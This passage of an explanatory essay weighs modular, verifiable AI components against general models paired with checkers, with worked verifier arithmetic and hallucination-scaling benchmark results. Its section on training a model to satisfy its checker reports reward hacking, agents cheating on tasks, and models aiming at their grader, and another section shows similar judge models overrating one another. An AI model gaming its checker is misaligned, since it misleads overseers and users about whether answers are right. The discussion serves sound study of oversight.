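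Checking each component separately does not guarantee that the combined answer is correct. For example, if someone asks whether a medicine is safe on a mountain trek, a pharmacology model and an altitude model might each give a correct reply, but the coordinating model would still have to account for how altitude changes the drug's effect. That requires some of the broad knowledge the design was meant to avoid.

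### Checking can be easier than producing

In a graph-colouring puzzle, the solver colours a set of points so that no two points joined by a line have the same colour. With 100 points and three colours, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Finding a valid one can be very hard, but checking one only requires looking at each line once. Formal proofs have the same advantage. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, however hard it was to find.

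Ammann hopes to extend this advantage to physical systems such as power grids. Engineers can show that a system is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling until the system settles. A neural network can search for a suitable function, and a small trusted program can check the result with far less computation.

But language models can struggle to check answers that a simple program could check easily. Kambhampati and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve graph-colouring puzzles and, separately, to verify colourings. It was no better at verifying than at solving. When it criticised its own answers, the results got worse, because it sometimes rejected correct colourings that it had found by luck. General models have since become better at checking. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 cut its wrong answers by about two thirds by comparing two of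 its own attempts. This is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

Answers to many real questions are hard to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that testing a candidate answer takes almost no effort in mathematics and program search, whereas a biomedical experiment is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Checking a historical claim can take as much knowledge as making it. The case for separate, checkable components is therefore very strong for proofs and for software with exact requirements, but these are only a small part of what people ask chatbots about.

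### Updating and auditing one part at a time

When a television station such as KTNV-TV changes owners, an editor can update a knowledge graph by changing one link. A language model stores the same fact somewhere in billions of parameters, where nobody can simply look it up and correct it. Retraining can also have side effects because, as Karpas and colleagues note, teaching a model a new task can damage its performance on old ones. Its developers may then have to train it on everything again.

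A narrow part is also easier to test thoroughly. The opinion article *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of computer chips. Manufacturers measure how errors increase with clock speed, then state a safe operating range. Nobody has found a comparable range of questions within which a language model never hallucinates. For software, Ammann cites HACMS, a US military research programme that built formally verified components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

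However, an audit of the parts doesn't cover the whole system. Dietterich warns that what a language model learned in training can interfere with the documents a search component gives it. This can happen even if both parts passed their own tests. Formal verification has also scaled badly, because the work grows quickly as systems get larger. Ammann expects AI to reduce that work, and her programme is based on that expectation.

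### Locating faults

The calculator experiments show how useful it can be to know which part failed. The calculator did the arithmetic correctly, so every wrong answer came from the router passing it the wrong numbers or operations. When the numbers appeared as words, a router trained only on digits got 15.6% of questions right, compared with 98.8% for one trained on number words instead. If one network had done the whole job, the researchers would have had to find out whether it was misreading the questions or getting the arithmetic wrong.

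Most systems have no component as dependable as a calculator. Suppose a chatbot with web search gives last year's tax threshold because the search engine returned one current page and two old ones, and the language model relied on the old ones. An engineer could reasonably blame the search ranking, the language model, or the website that left the old pages up. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some AI components have no formal specification, so there may be no exact test of whether such a component has failed.

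Even so, the engineer can read the three pages and see where the old figure came from. A model that answers from its parameters leaves no such record. Separate components make a fault easier to narrow down, even when the engineer can't tell which one caused it.

### Small parts cost less

Suppose a large model costs 20 times as much per answer as a small one, and a system uses the large model only when the small model's answer fails a check. If the small model costs 1 per answer, the check is free, and a share f of answers fail, the average cost per question is 1 + 20f. This is less than 20, the cost of always using the large model, as long as fewer than 95% of answers fail.

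That is a strong argument, but it depends on the check. Without one, the system can't tell which answers to send to the large model, so the user pays less but gets the small model's mistakes. A small model also doesn't have to be specialised, as Willison's example of Qwen 3.8 shows.

Developers must pay to build and maintain specialised models, which can quickly become obsolete, as ARIA concluded. The cost argument is stronger for tools and checkers. Kambhampati and colleagues say that a conventional planning program, where one exists, can be orders of magnitude cheaper to run than a language model in a loop. Dalrymple and colleagues add that developers must repeat a thorough set of tests for each new model but could reuse a good specification and verification method.

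### Errors at the joins and missing specifications

The main objection to modular systems is that they can be unreliable even when each component works well. If an answer passes through five hand-offs that are each right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 90% of answers will have no errors.

Karpas and colleagues found a much worse case when they trained a router on questions with one operation and tested it on questions such as "What is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8?" The router passed the right calculation to the calculator 1% of the time. LLM-Modulo has a similar weakness, because the language model has to translate its plan for the critics. A program can catch syntax errors in the translation, but it may miss a well-formed translation of the wrong plan.

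Karpas and colleagues reply that training a router takes work, but often a manageable amount. With the right training examples, their router became almost perfect on basic arithmetic. However, they could generate as many examples as they liked and knew the correct answer to each, which developers of a system for open-ended medical questions couldn't do.

Missing specifications are a harder problem. Among the examples Dalrymple and colleagues give of how their design might work is translating software between programming languages. The specification is that the new program behaves equivalently to the old one and avoids certain security flaws. A verifier can check this, at least for simpler programs. For a medical AI system, the specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. This is an aim, but it doesn't include a way for a program to check whether an answer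 meets it.

Truthfulness has the same difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues mention it as a property that people might want to specify, but they say a rule against lying is hard to formalise. A simpler rule may not help for long. If every claim must have a citation, for example, a system can comply by citing irrelevant pages.

Proponents of separate, checkable components argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that engineers can sometimes specify what a whole system must do even when they can't specify each part. For instance, an engineer can define a safe distance between a self-driving car and other objects without defining what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian. AI can also help people write specifications and find cases where two versions disagree.

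These replies work best where people can agree on a measurable outcome, and ARIA's move towards cybersecurity fits that pattern. Ammann also wants to apply formal methods to fields such as climate science and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain and evidence comes in many forms. She says the programme may have to verify consistency there instead of correctness. Such a checker could reject a climate model that contradicted itself, but it would accept one that was consistent but wrong.

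## Pairing a general model with a checker

When ARIA cancelled its specialised systems and kept its proof tools, it chose to have general models propose answers and separate programs accept or reject them. People who hold this third position see scaling general models and building verifiable components as complements, because progress on either makes the other more useful.

### Compound AI systems

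Matei Zaharia and colleagues gave the position its usual name in a February 2024 blog post, *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*. A compound AI system uses several interacting parts to handle a task, such as repeated calls to a model, a search tool, or a program that runs tests. In one hypothetical example from the post, the best model solves 30% of the problems in a coding contest, and tripling its training budget would raise that to 35%. A system that draws many programs from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%.

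Later statements are at least as confident. In *Towards Resource-Efficient Compound AI Systems*, Choudhry, Choukse and colleagues write that such systems have become essential for complex tasks, though they think current ones waste computing resources. Jared Quincy Davis, a co-author of the 2024 post, argued in a July 2025 episode of the TWIML AI podcast, *Infrastructure Scaling and Compound AI Systems with Jared Quincy Davis*, that combining several models can be faster, more accurate and cheaper than using one.

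But a compound system, such as a chatbot with web search, doesn't have to check anything. In the coding example, the gain depends on the tests, because without them the system couldn't tell which of the many programs it generated was right.

### How much a checker adds

Three numbers determine how far a user can trust the answers that get past a checker:

- p is the share of the general model's answers that are right.
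- t is the share of right answers that the checker accepts.
- f is the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts.

Of all the model's answers, a share pt are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, the model gets 800 right, and the checker accepts 760 of those. It also accepts 40 of the 200 wrong answers. The user sees the 800 accepted answers, 95% of which are right. A model with no checker would have to be right 95% of the time to be as reliable.

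| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% model, unchecked | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% |
| 80% model, checked | 760 | 40 | 200 | 95% |
| 95% model, unchecked | 950 | 50 | 0 | 95% |

The checked system leaves a fifth of the questions unanswered, so it is less useful than the 95% model for most purposes. If a wrong answer again does L times as much harm as a right one does good, adding the checker to the 80% model is worthwhile whenever L is more than 1/4, which is true of almost any serious use. But the checked system beats the unchecked 95% model only when L is more than 19.

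The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds after checking = odds before checking × t/f

In the example, the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before checking and t/f is 4.75, so the odds for an accepted answer are 19 to 1. Because the two quantities multiply, any improvement in the model's odds raises the odds after checking by the same factor. Raising the model's accuracy from 80% to 90% makes 97.7% of accepted answers right. Halving the false-acceptance rate instead gives 97.4%, and doing both gives 98.8%. The better model leaves 12.5% of questions unanswered, compared with 22% for the stricter checker.

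The checker removes four fifths of the errors from both models, catching 160 wrong answers per 1,000 questions from the model that is 80% accurate and 40 from the one that is 95% accurate. Someone who needs very reliable answers would therefore still want it for the better model, as long as that model's remaining errors are no harder to catch. This is the best argument for treating scaling and verifiable components as complements, and it partly answers the absorption argument.

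Real checks on factual answers can be weaker than the one in the example. When Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 withhold any answer that didn't match its own second attempt, the system kept about 86% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so t/f was about 2.7.

### When right answers are rare

A checker is much less useful when the model is nearly always wrong, as it may be on a very hard research problem. Suppose only 1% of the model's answers are right, and the checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only about 16% of the accepted answers are right, even though this checker accepts wrong answers at a quarter of the rate of the one in the previous example. The same problem arises when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease.

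For 95% of accepted answers to be right, the false-acceptance rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, meaning the checker accepts one in 2,000 wrong answers. If the rate were zero, every accepted answer would be right, and the only drawback would be the computation needed to make about 105 attempts, on average, for each accepted answer. This is why Lean, with a false-acceptance rate near zero, can make a model useful even when almost all of its proofs fail. A claim checker that is right 95% of the time would accept too many wrong answers to do the same for a model's guesses about history.

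### Why retrying stops helping

When the checker rejects an answer, the system can ask the model again. The formula has no term for the number of attempts, so more attempts don't make up for a weak model. On any one question, they raise the chance that the checker will accept some answer, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right.

Retrying can make the accepted answers less reliable across a set of questions. Suppose the model with 80% accuracy is always right on 800 easy questions and always wrong on 200 hard ones. On each retry of a hard question it gives a new wrong answer, and the checker judges every answer independently.

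| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| 2 | 798 | 72 | 92% |
| 3 | 800 | 98 | 89% |
| No limit | 800 | 200 | 80% |

The system soon answers all the easy questions, so further attempts go almost entirely to the hard ones, where any answer the checker accepts is wrong. With no limit on attempts, the accepted answers are no more reliable than the model's answers without a checker.

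Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They used two sets of short programming tasks, each with a basic set of tests that acted as the checker and a much longer set that showed which accepted programs really worked. On one of the sets of tasks, they drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. One program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers.

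Weaker models wrote more of these faulty programs that passed. Even with unlimited attempts, many of these models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. The researchers also calculated how many attempts a user should allow, assuming computation was free. When a faulty program did four times as much harm as a working one did good, the best limit was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the harm was high enough, the best limit was zero, so the user would do better not to ask the model at all.

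Those models are old, and Stroebl and colleagues found that false acceptances rose much more slowly with the number of attempts for some models than for others, for reasons they couldn't identify. The exact limits are therefore a poor guide to current systems. But the formula implies a ceiling for any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers, including the tests in the 2024 blog post's hypothetical coding system. That system could reach 80% only if its tests rarely passed a faulty program.

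### Combining weak checkers

One remedy is to use several checkers and accept an answer only if they all accept it. Suppose two checkers each accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they accept about 90% of right answers and only 4% of wrong ones. With the model that is right 80% of the time, 98.9% of accepted answers would be right, though 27% of questions would go unanswered.

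A gentler method is to weight each checker's score and add them up. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did this in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), using language-model judges and scoring models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their system, Weaver, estimated each checker's accuracy and gave the better ones more weight. It then picked the highest-scoring of many answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open general model. The chosen answers were right 87.7% of the time on average across tests of reasoning and mathematics, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model with much more training in reasoning. That is a large gain from individually unreliable checkers. But Weaver ranks answers and always returns one, so the result doesn't show how well it would recognise that every answer is wrong.

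Developers can also train a model to check itself. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, built training examples in these steps:

1. The model answers a factual question.
2. A stronger model writes a related question that probes the answer, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about something the answer implies.
3. The first model answers the probing question without seeing its earlier answer.
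4. It answers the original question again, this time with the probing question and its answer in view.
5. A judge decides whether the two answers to the original question are consistent. If they aren't, the example ends in "I don't know."

Some of these examples contain false answers, which the model might learn to repeat. To prevent this, the researchers kept the false steps in the text but left them out of the training objective, so that the model still practised responding to mistakes.

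On trivia questions, the method cut the wrong answers of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, from 22.0% to 9.7% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.3%. This raised the odds of an answer being right by a factor of 2.2, from 3.5:1 to about 7.7:1, similar to the gain GPT-5 got from comparing two of its own answers. Simply comparing repeated answers worked badly for some small models. It cut Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers from 40.5% to 1.7%, but also cut its right answers from 55.5% to 14.8%.

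Checks of this kind detect inconsistency. If a model has learned a false date so well that it gives the same one however the question is worded, the date will pass the check.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a different company's model as the checker helps with this problem only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. The evidence suggests that they often make the same ones.

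In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They used two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the other with 349 models and about 12,000. On the first, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

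For example, suppose the checker is a second model that answers each four-option question itself, accepts only answers that match its own, and is wrong on half of the questions that the first model gets wrong. If the two models picked their wrong options independently, the false-acceptance rate would be about 17%, but at the measured 60% agreement it is 30%. With the 80% model and t at 95%, this increase raises the share of accepted answers that are wrong from about 4% to about 7%.

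Kim and colleagues tested this arrangement by having some models grade others without an answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated models more accurate than itself because it couldn't credit right answers to questions it had got wrong. If a general model becomes more accurate than its checker, the checker will therefore reject more of the model's right answers.

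Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two very accurate models will agree most of the time just because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models pick the same option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. For example, if two models each give the right option an 80% probability on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 65%. If their observed agreement is 75%, their similarity is about 0.28, compared with 0 for independent models.

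They then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, again without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since the more similar models were often more accurate too, but a clear link remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for it. For example, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model to be correct, against 67% for a Llama model, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

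Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. They could not establish why. Both papers measured shared errors with multiple-choice questions, and most of the models tested are now well behind the best. If the trend has continued, though, it weakens the case for treating the model and checker as complements, because scaling would raise both the model's accuracy and the false-acceptance rate of any checker built from a similar model.

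A checker that relies on different evidence should share fewer errors with the model. A calculator doesn't share a language model's mistakes in arithmetic, and a claim checker that reads the original document can catch a false date that every general model has learned, although claim checkers also make mistakes. The same paper gives some evidence that differences between models help in training too. Small models, each tuned to one task, labelled training examples for larger general models. Training on these examples raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75% to about 82%, above the small models' average of 79%. The gains were largest on tasks where the small and large models had differed most.

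### Training a model to satisfy its checker

The formula also treats the false-acceptance rate as fixed. This is reasonable if the model was developed without the checker, but not once developers reward the model for answers the checker accepts, because an accepted wrong answer earns the same reward as a right one.

Suppose training doesn't make the 80% model more accurate, but teaches it to phrase its wrong answers so that the checker accepts 80% of them instead of 20%. The checker now accepts 92% of all answers, up from 80%. A developer who watches only the acceptance rate would think the model had improved, even though the share of accepted answers that are right has fallen from 95% to 83%.

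Researchers usually call this reward hacking, and it still happens with current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark that uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Of the 20 models covered, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, tested in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs. Gray Swan designed the scenarios, so the rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

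OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related behaviour, "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning turns to how it will be graded or rewarded. A model can think about its grader and still answer honestly, as a student can, but it would need to think about the grader in order to aim at it instead of the task. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, of aiming at the grader. Mowshowitz writes that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, with no measurement of how often it happens.

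Developers can detect the problem by keeping a second, better checker out of training and comparing the two checkers' results. The longer tests in the coding experiment served as this second checker. Stroebl and colleagues point out that the faulty programs would have gone undetected if the same basic tests had been used both to accept programs and to score the models. For many subjects, however, the only better checker is a human expert, who is slow and expensive.

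### Judging open-ended research

Research proposals are hard for any checker to judge, because no test can show in advance which of two ideas is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, discussing disagreements and revising their scores. At first they agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements they felt strongly confident about. The final test keeps only confident judgements in which the two proposals were at least two points apart. This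 leaves 92 pairs, on which the researchers agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly better than chance. At 60%, a judge picks the better proposal 1.5 times for each mistake, compared with 3.3 times for the human experts.

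Baig and colleagues found two biases that explain some of the failures. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved consistently with more computation.

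General ability evidently doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The test is a limited measure of truth because its labels record which proposal experts preferred, and nobody has carried out the projects to see who was right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and had no web search.

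Models do much better when experiments can correct them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, each with a score to improve. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate coding model ran the experiments. The best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much. The model could test an idea within hours and drop it if it failed, whereas the model in TASTE had only its own judgement.

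Political science shows a similar split. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A model can check a study design against textbook rules, but no comparable rules exist for judging whether a question is worth asking.

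## Whether larger models make fewer false statements

Both routes gain from a more accurate general model, so the choice between them depends partly on what scaling does to errors. A larger model usually gets more answers right, but it may also attempt questions that a smaller one would have declined, and get some of those wrong. If A is a model's accuracy and h is its hallucination rate, then:

share of all questions answered wrongly = h × (1 − A)

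Scaling tends to raise A. It reduces false statements only if h doesn't rise enough to cancel the gain.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides the best-known early evidence against scaling. It tests models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave the uninformative reply "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

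Lin and colleagues call the second kind of answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. A model that predicts text better should repeat such falsehoods more often, such as the wrong founding year that most web pages give for the town.

They graded each answer for truth and for informativeness. A reply such as "I have no comment" counted as true but uninformative. The results for GPT-3 were:

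| Parameters | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 12.6% | 68.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.4% |
| 175 billion | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.6% |

The largest model made the most false statements, but the smallest one scored better mainly because so many of its answers were uninformative. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of answers that were true but uninformative fell by about 21 percentage points, while the share that were true and informative rose by about 4 points and the share that were false rose by about 17. When a person took the test with internet access, 94% of their answers were true, and 87% were both true and informative.

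The choice of questions exaggerated the effect somewhat. Lin and colleagues tried 437 of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and kept only those it didn't consistently get right, which lowered that model's score. On the other 380 questions, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. Another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, also became less truthful with size. Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so the misconceptions seem to have caused much of the decline.

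Later training mostly reversed the trend. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, again improved with size among its largest versions on a multiple-choice version of the test. So did Gopher, which learned from more carefully filtered text, and an Anthropic model trained further to answer as if prompted to be helpful and honest. Without that extra training, Anthropic's model also became less truthful as it grew.

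Scores improved slowly with size. Lin and colleagues extrapolated InstructGPT's trend and calculated that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for a person, though they expected faster progress in practice. Chinchilla scored higher than the larger Gopher, which also suggests that size was the wrong variable to extrapolate from.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) collected other tasks on which larger models did worse. Some of these trends reversed as models grew further. A decline in performance from small to medium-sized models is therefore weak evidence about much larger ones.

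### From avoiding questions to answering them wrongly

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied ordinary tasks instead of misconceptions. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, city geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rewriting a timetable. They phrased each kind of task in 15 ways and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusals and anything else that isn't an answer).

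Larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers. They also avoided fewer questions, but wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. Zhou and colleagues measured incorrect answers as a share of incorrect and avoidant answers combined, which is close to the hallucination rate. This share rose considerably with scale.

Part of this came from post-training. Zhou and colleagues compared LLaMA and BLOOM models before and after it, with the same pretraining in each pair, and the post-trained versions avoided answering much less often and made many more errors. But among models with no post-training, the larger ones also gave more wrong answers. Many of the avoidant responses from these models were text that nobody could interpret as an answer, such as an irrelevant sentence in reply to a sum, rather than signs of caution. Some of the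 increase in errors therefore reflects models learning to attempt the task.

"Less reliable" in the paper's title also refers to how well users can predict errors. A model that can add 50-digit numbers may still fail at "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which users could safely assume the answer was right.

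In a separate study, participants who judged whether models' answers were correct reliably noticed errors only in easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify. This weakens the case for relying on ordinary users to check models' answers.

The study left out models that use tools or advanced reasoning methods. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but examples alone can't show how common the failures are. They also suggested that developers had caused much of the problem by penalising hedged answers, and that different training could make models cautious again. OpenAI's results on SimpleQA support this view, since the newer of the two small models it compared abstained far more often.

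### What AA-Omniscience shows about size

AA-Omniscience separates knowledge from guessing on a larger scale. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. They tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard, so error rates are much higher than a user would see on everyday questions.

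When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the best net score, 4.8, because it guessed less. Among models with published parameters, accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

Results that Jackson and colleagues published by March 2026 make it possible to compare models of different sizes within the same family. The last column of this table is h × (1 − A). The Qwen3 and Claude models wrote out reasoning before answering.

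| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 6% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen3 14B | 15% | 75% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B | 17% | 82% | 68% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18% | 77% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4% | 84% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8% | 99% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 90% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 42% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 75% | 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 17% | 26% | 22% |
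| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 47% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 60% | 32% |

Accuracy rises with size in every family, while the hallucination rate sometimes rises and sometimes falls. The larger Llama model got more than twice as many questions right as the smaller one, but it also gave wrong answers to 60% of all questions, compared with 38% for the smaller model. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but Haiku is its smallest line and Opus its largest. Opus gave about 28 more right answers per hundred questions than Haiku, and 11 more wrong ones.

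More computation at answer time also had mixed effects. Raising GPT-5.2's effort from medium to the highest setting increased right answers from 38% to 44% of all questions, and wrong answers from 38% to 45%. Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from no written reasoning to maximum effort barely changed its accuracy but cut wrong answers from 42% to 33%.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 56% and 55%, but their hallucination rates were 91% and 50%. The newer model therefore gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions, compared with 40% for the older one. Greater size can't easily explain this improvement, since the newer model didn't answer more questions correctly.

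### From 39% to 79% in a year

The best accuracy rose quickly during 2026. Jackson and colleagues ranked GPT-5.5 first in April, with 57%, and Claude Fable 5.1 first by September, with 67%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the December leaderboard from Artificial Analysis.

| Date | Most accurate model | Accuracy | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
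| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| December 2026 (version 1.1) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because it uses version 1.1, launched in October. That version removed questions that were too easy to separate the models, so most models score lower on it. The improvement between September and December was therefore probably greater than the 12 points in the table. Leaked questions probably don't explain high scores, because when version 1.1 came out, the average net scores on the public and private questions were within 0.2 points of each other.

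Fable 5.2, the leader, has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, 12%. It failed to get 21% right, so it answered about 57% of those wrongly and gave a partial answer or abstained on the rest. Because Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, the true share could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Even the best-informed model, when it doesn't get a question right, is therefore more likely to give a wrong answer than to give a partial one or abstain.

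Other models decline to answer much more often. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium effort, has a hallucination rate of 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. But it answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Its accuracy is about 65% or below, because its net score is outside the top three and the third-highest is 64.

LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, has a hallucination rate of 8%. It probably gets few questions right, since no model under 2 billion parameters got more than 7% right in March. But such models now respond differently to questions they can't answer. LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct, an earlier model in the same series, had a hallucination rate of 85% on the original questions. Small models can evidently learn to abstain. Another small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate of all in September, at 1%.

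### Errors within long answers

AA-Omniscience tests short answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied longer answers, in which an early mistake can lead to others. Chakrabarti tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and smaller sets of OLMo and Llama models, on three collections of prompts. A Claude model split each answer into claims and checked them, using web search for two of the collections and a fixed set of pages for the third. Chakrabarti then estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start to the end of an answer.

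The paper's results don't support the opening claim of its abstract, "Bigger language models are less reliable", in the ordinary sense of "reliable". This table gives the Qwen3 results on LongFact++, the largest collection, with 401 topics. The error at the end is approximate, calculated from the error at the start and the relative rise.

| Parameters | Supported claims overall | Error at start | Relative rise | Error at end | Rise in points |
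|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.1% | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.7% | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 59.3% | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 65.0% | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 68.7% | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 75.2% | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

The share of supported claims doubles from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. Even the last claims in the 32-billion-parameter model's answers are more accurate than the first claims in the 1.7-billion-parameter model's. The OLMo and Llama models also improve with size on all three collections. Accuracy falls with size only between Qwen3's 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, from 67.2% to 65.1% on biographies and from 42.3% to 37.1% on topics from real chatbot conversations.

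The relative rise in errors within an answer grows with model size, from 87% at 4 billion parameters to 153% at 32 billion, partly because larger models start with fewer errors. The rise in percentage points shrinks from about 23 to 17.

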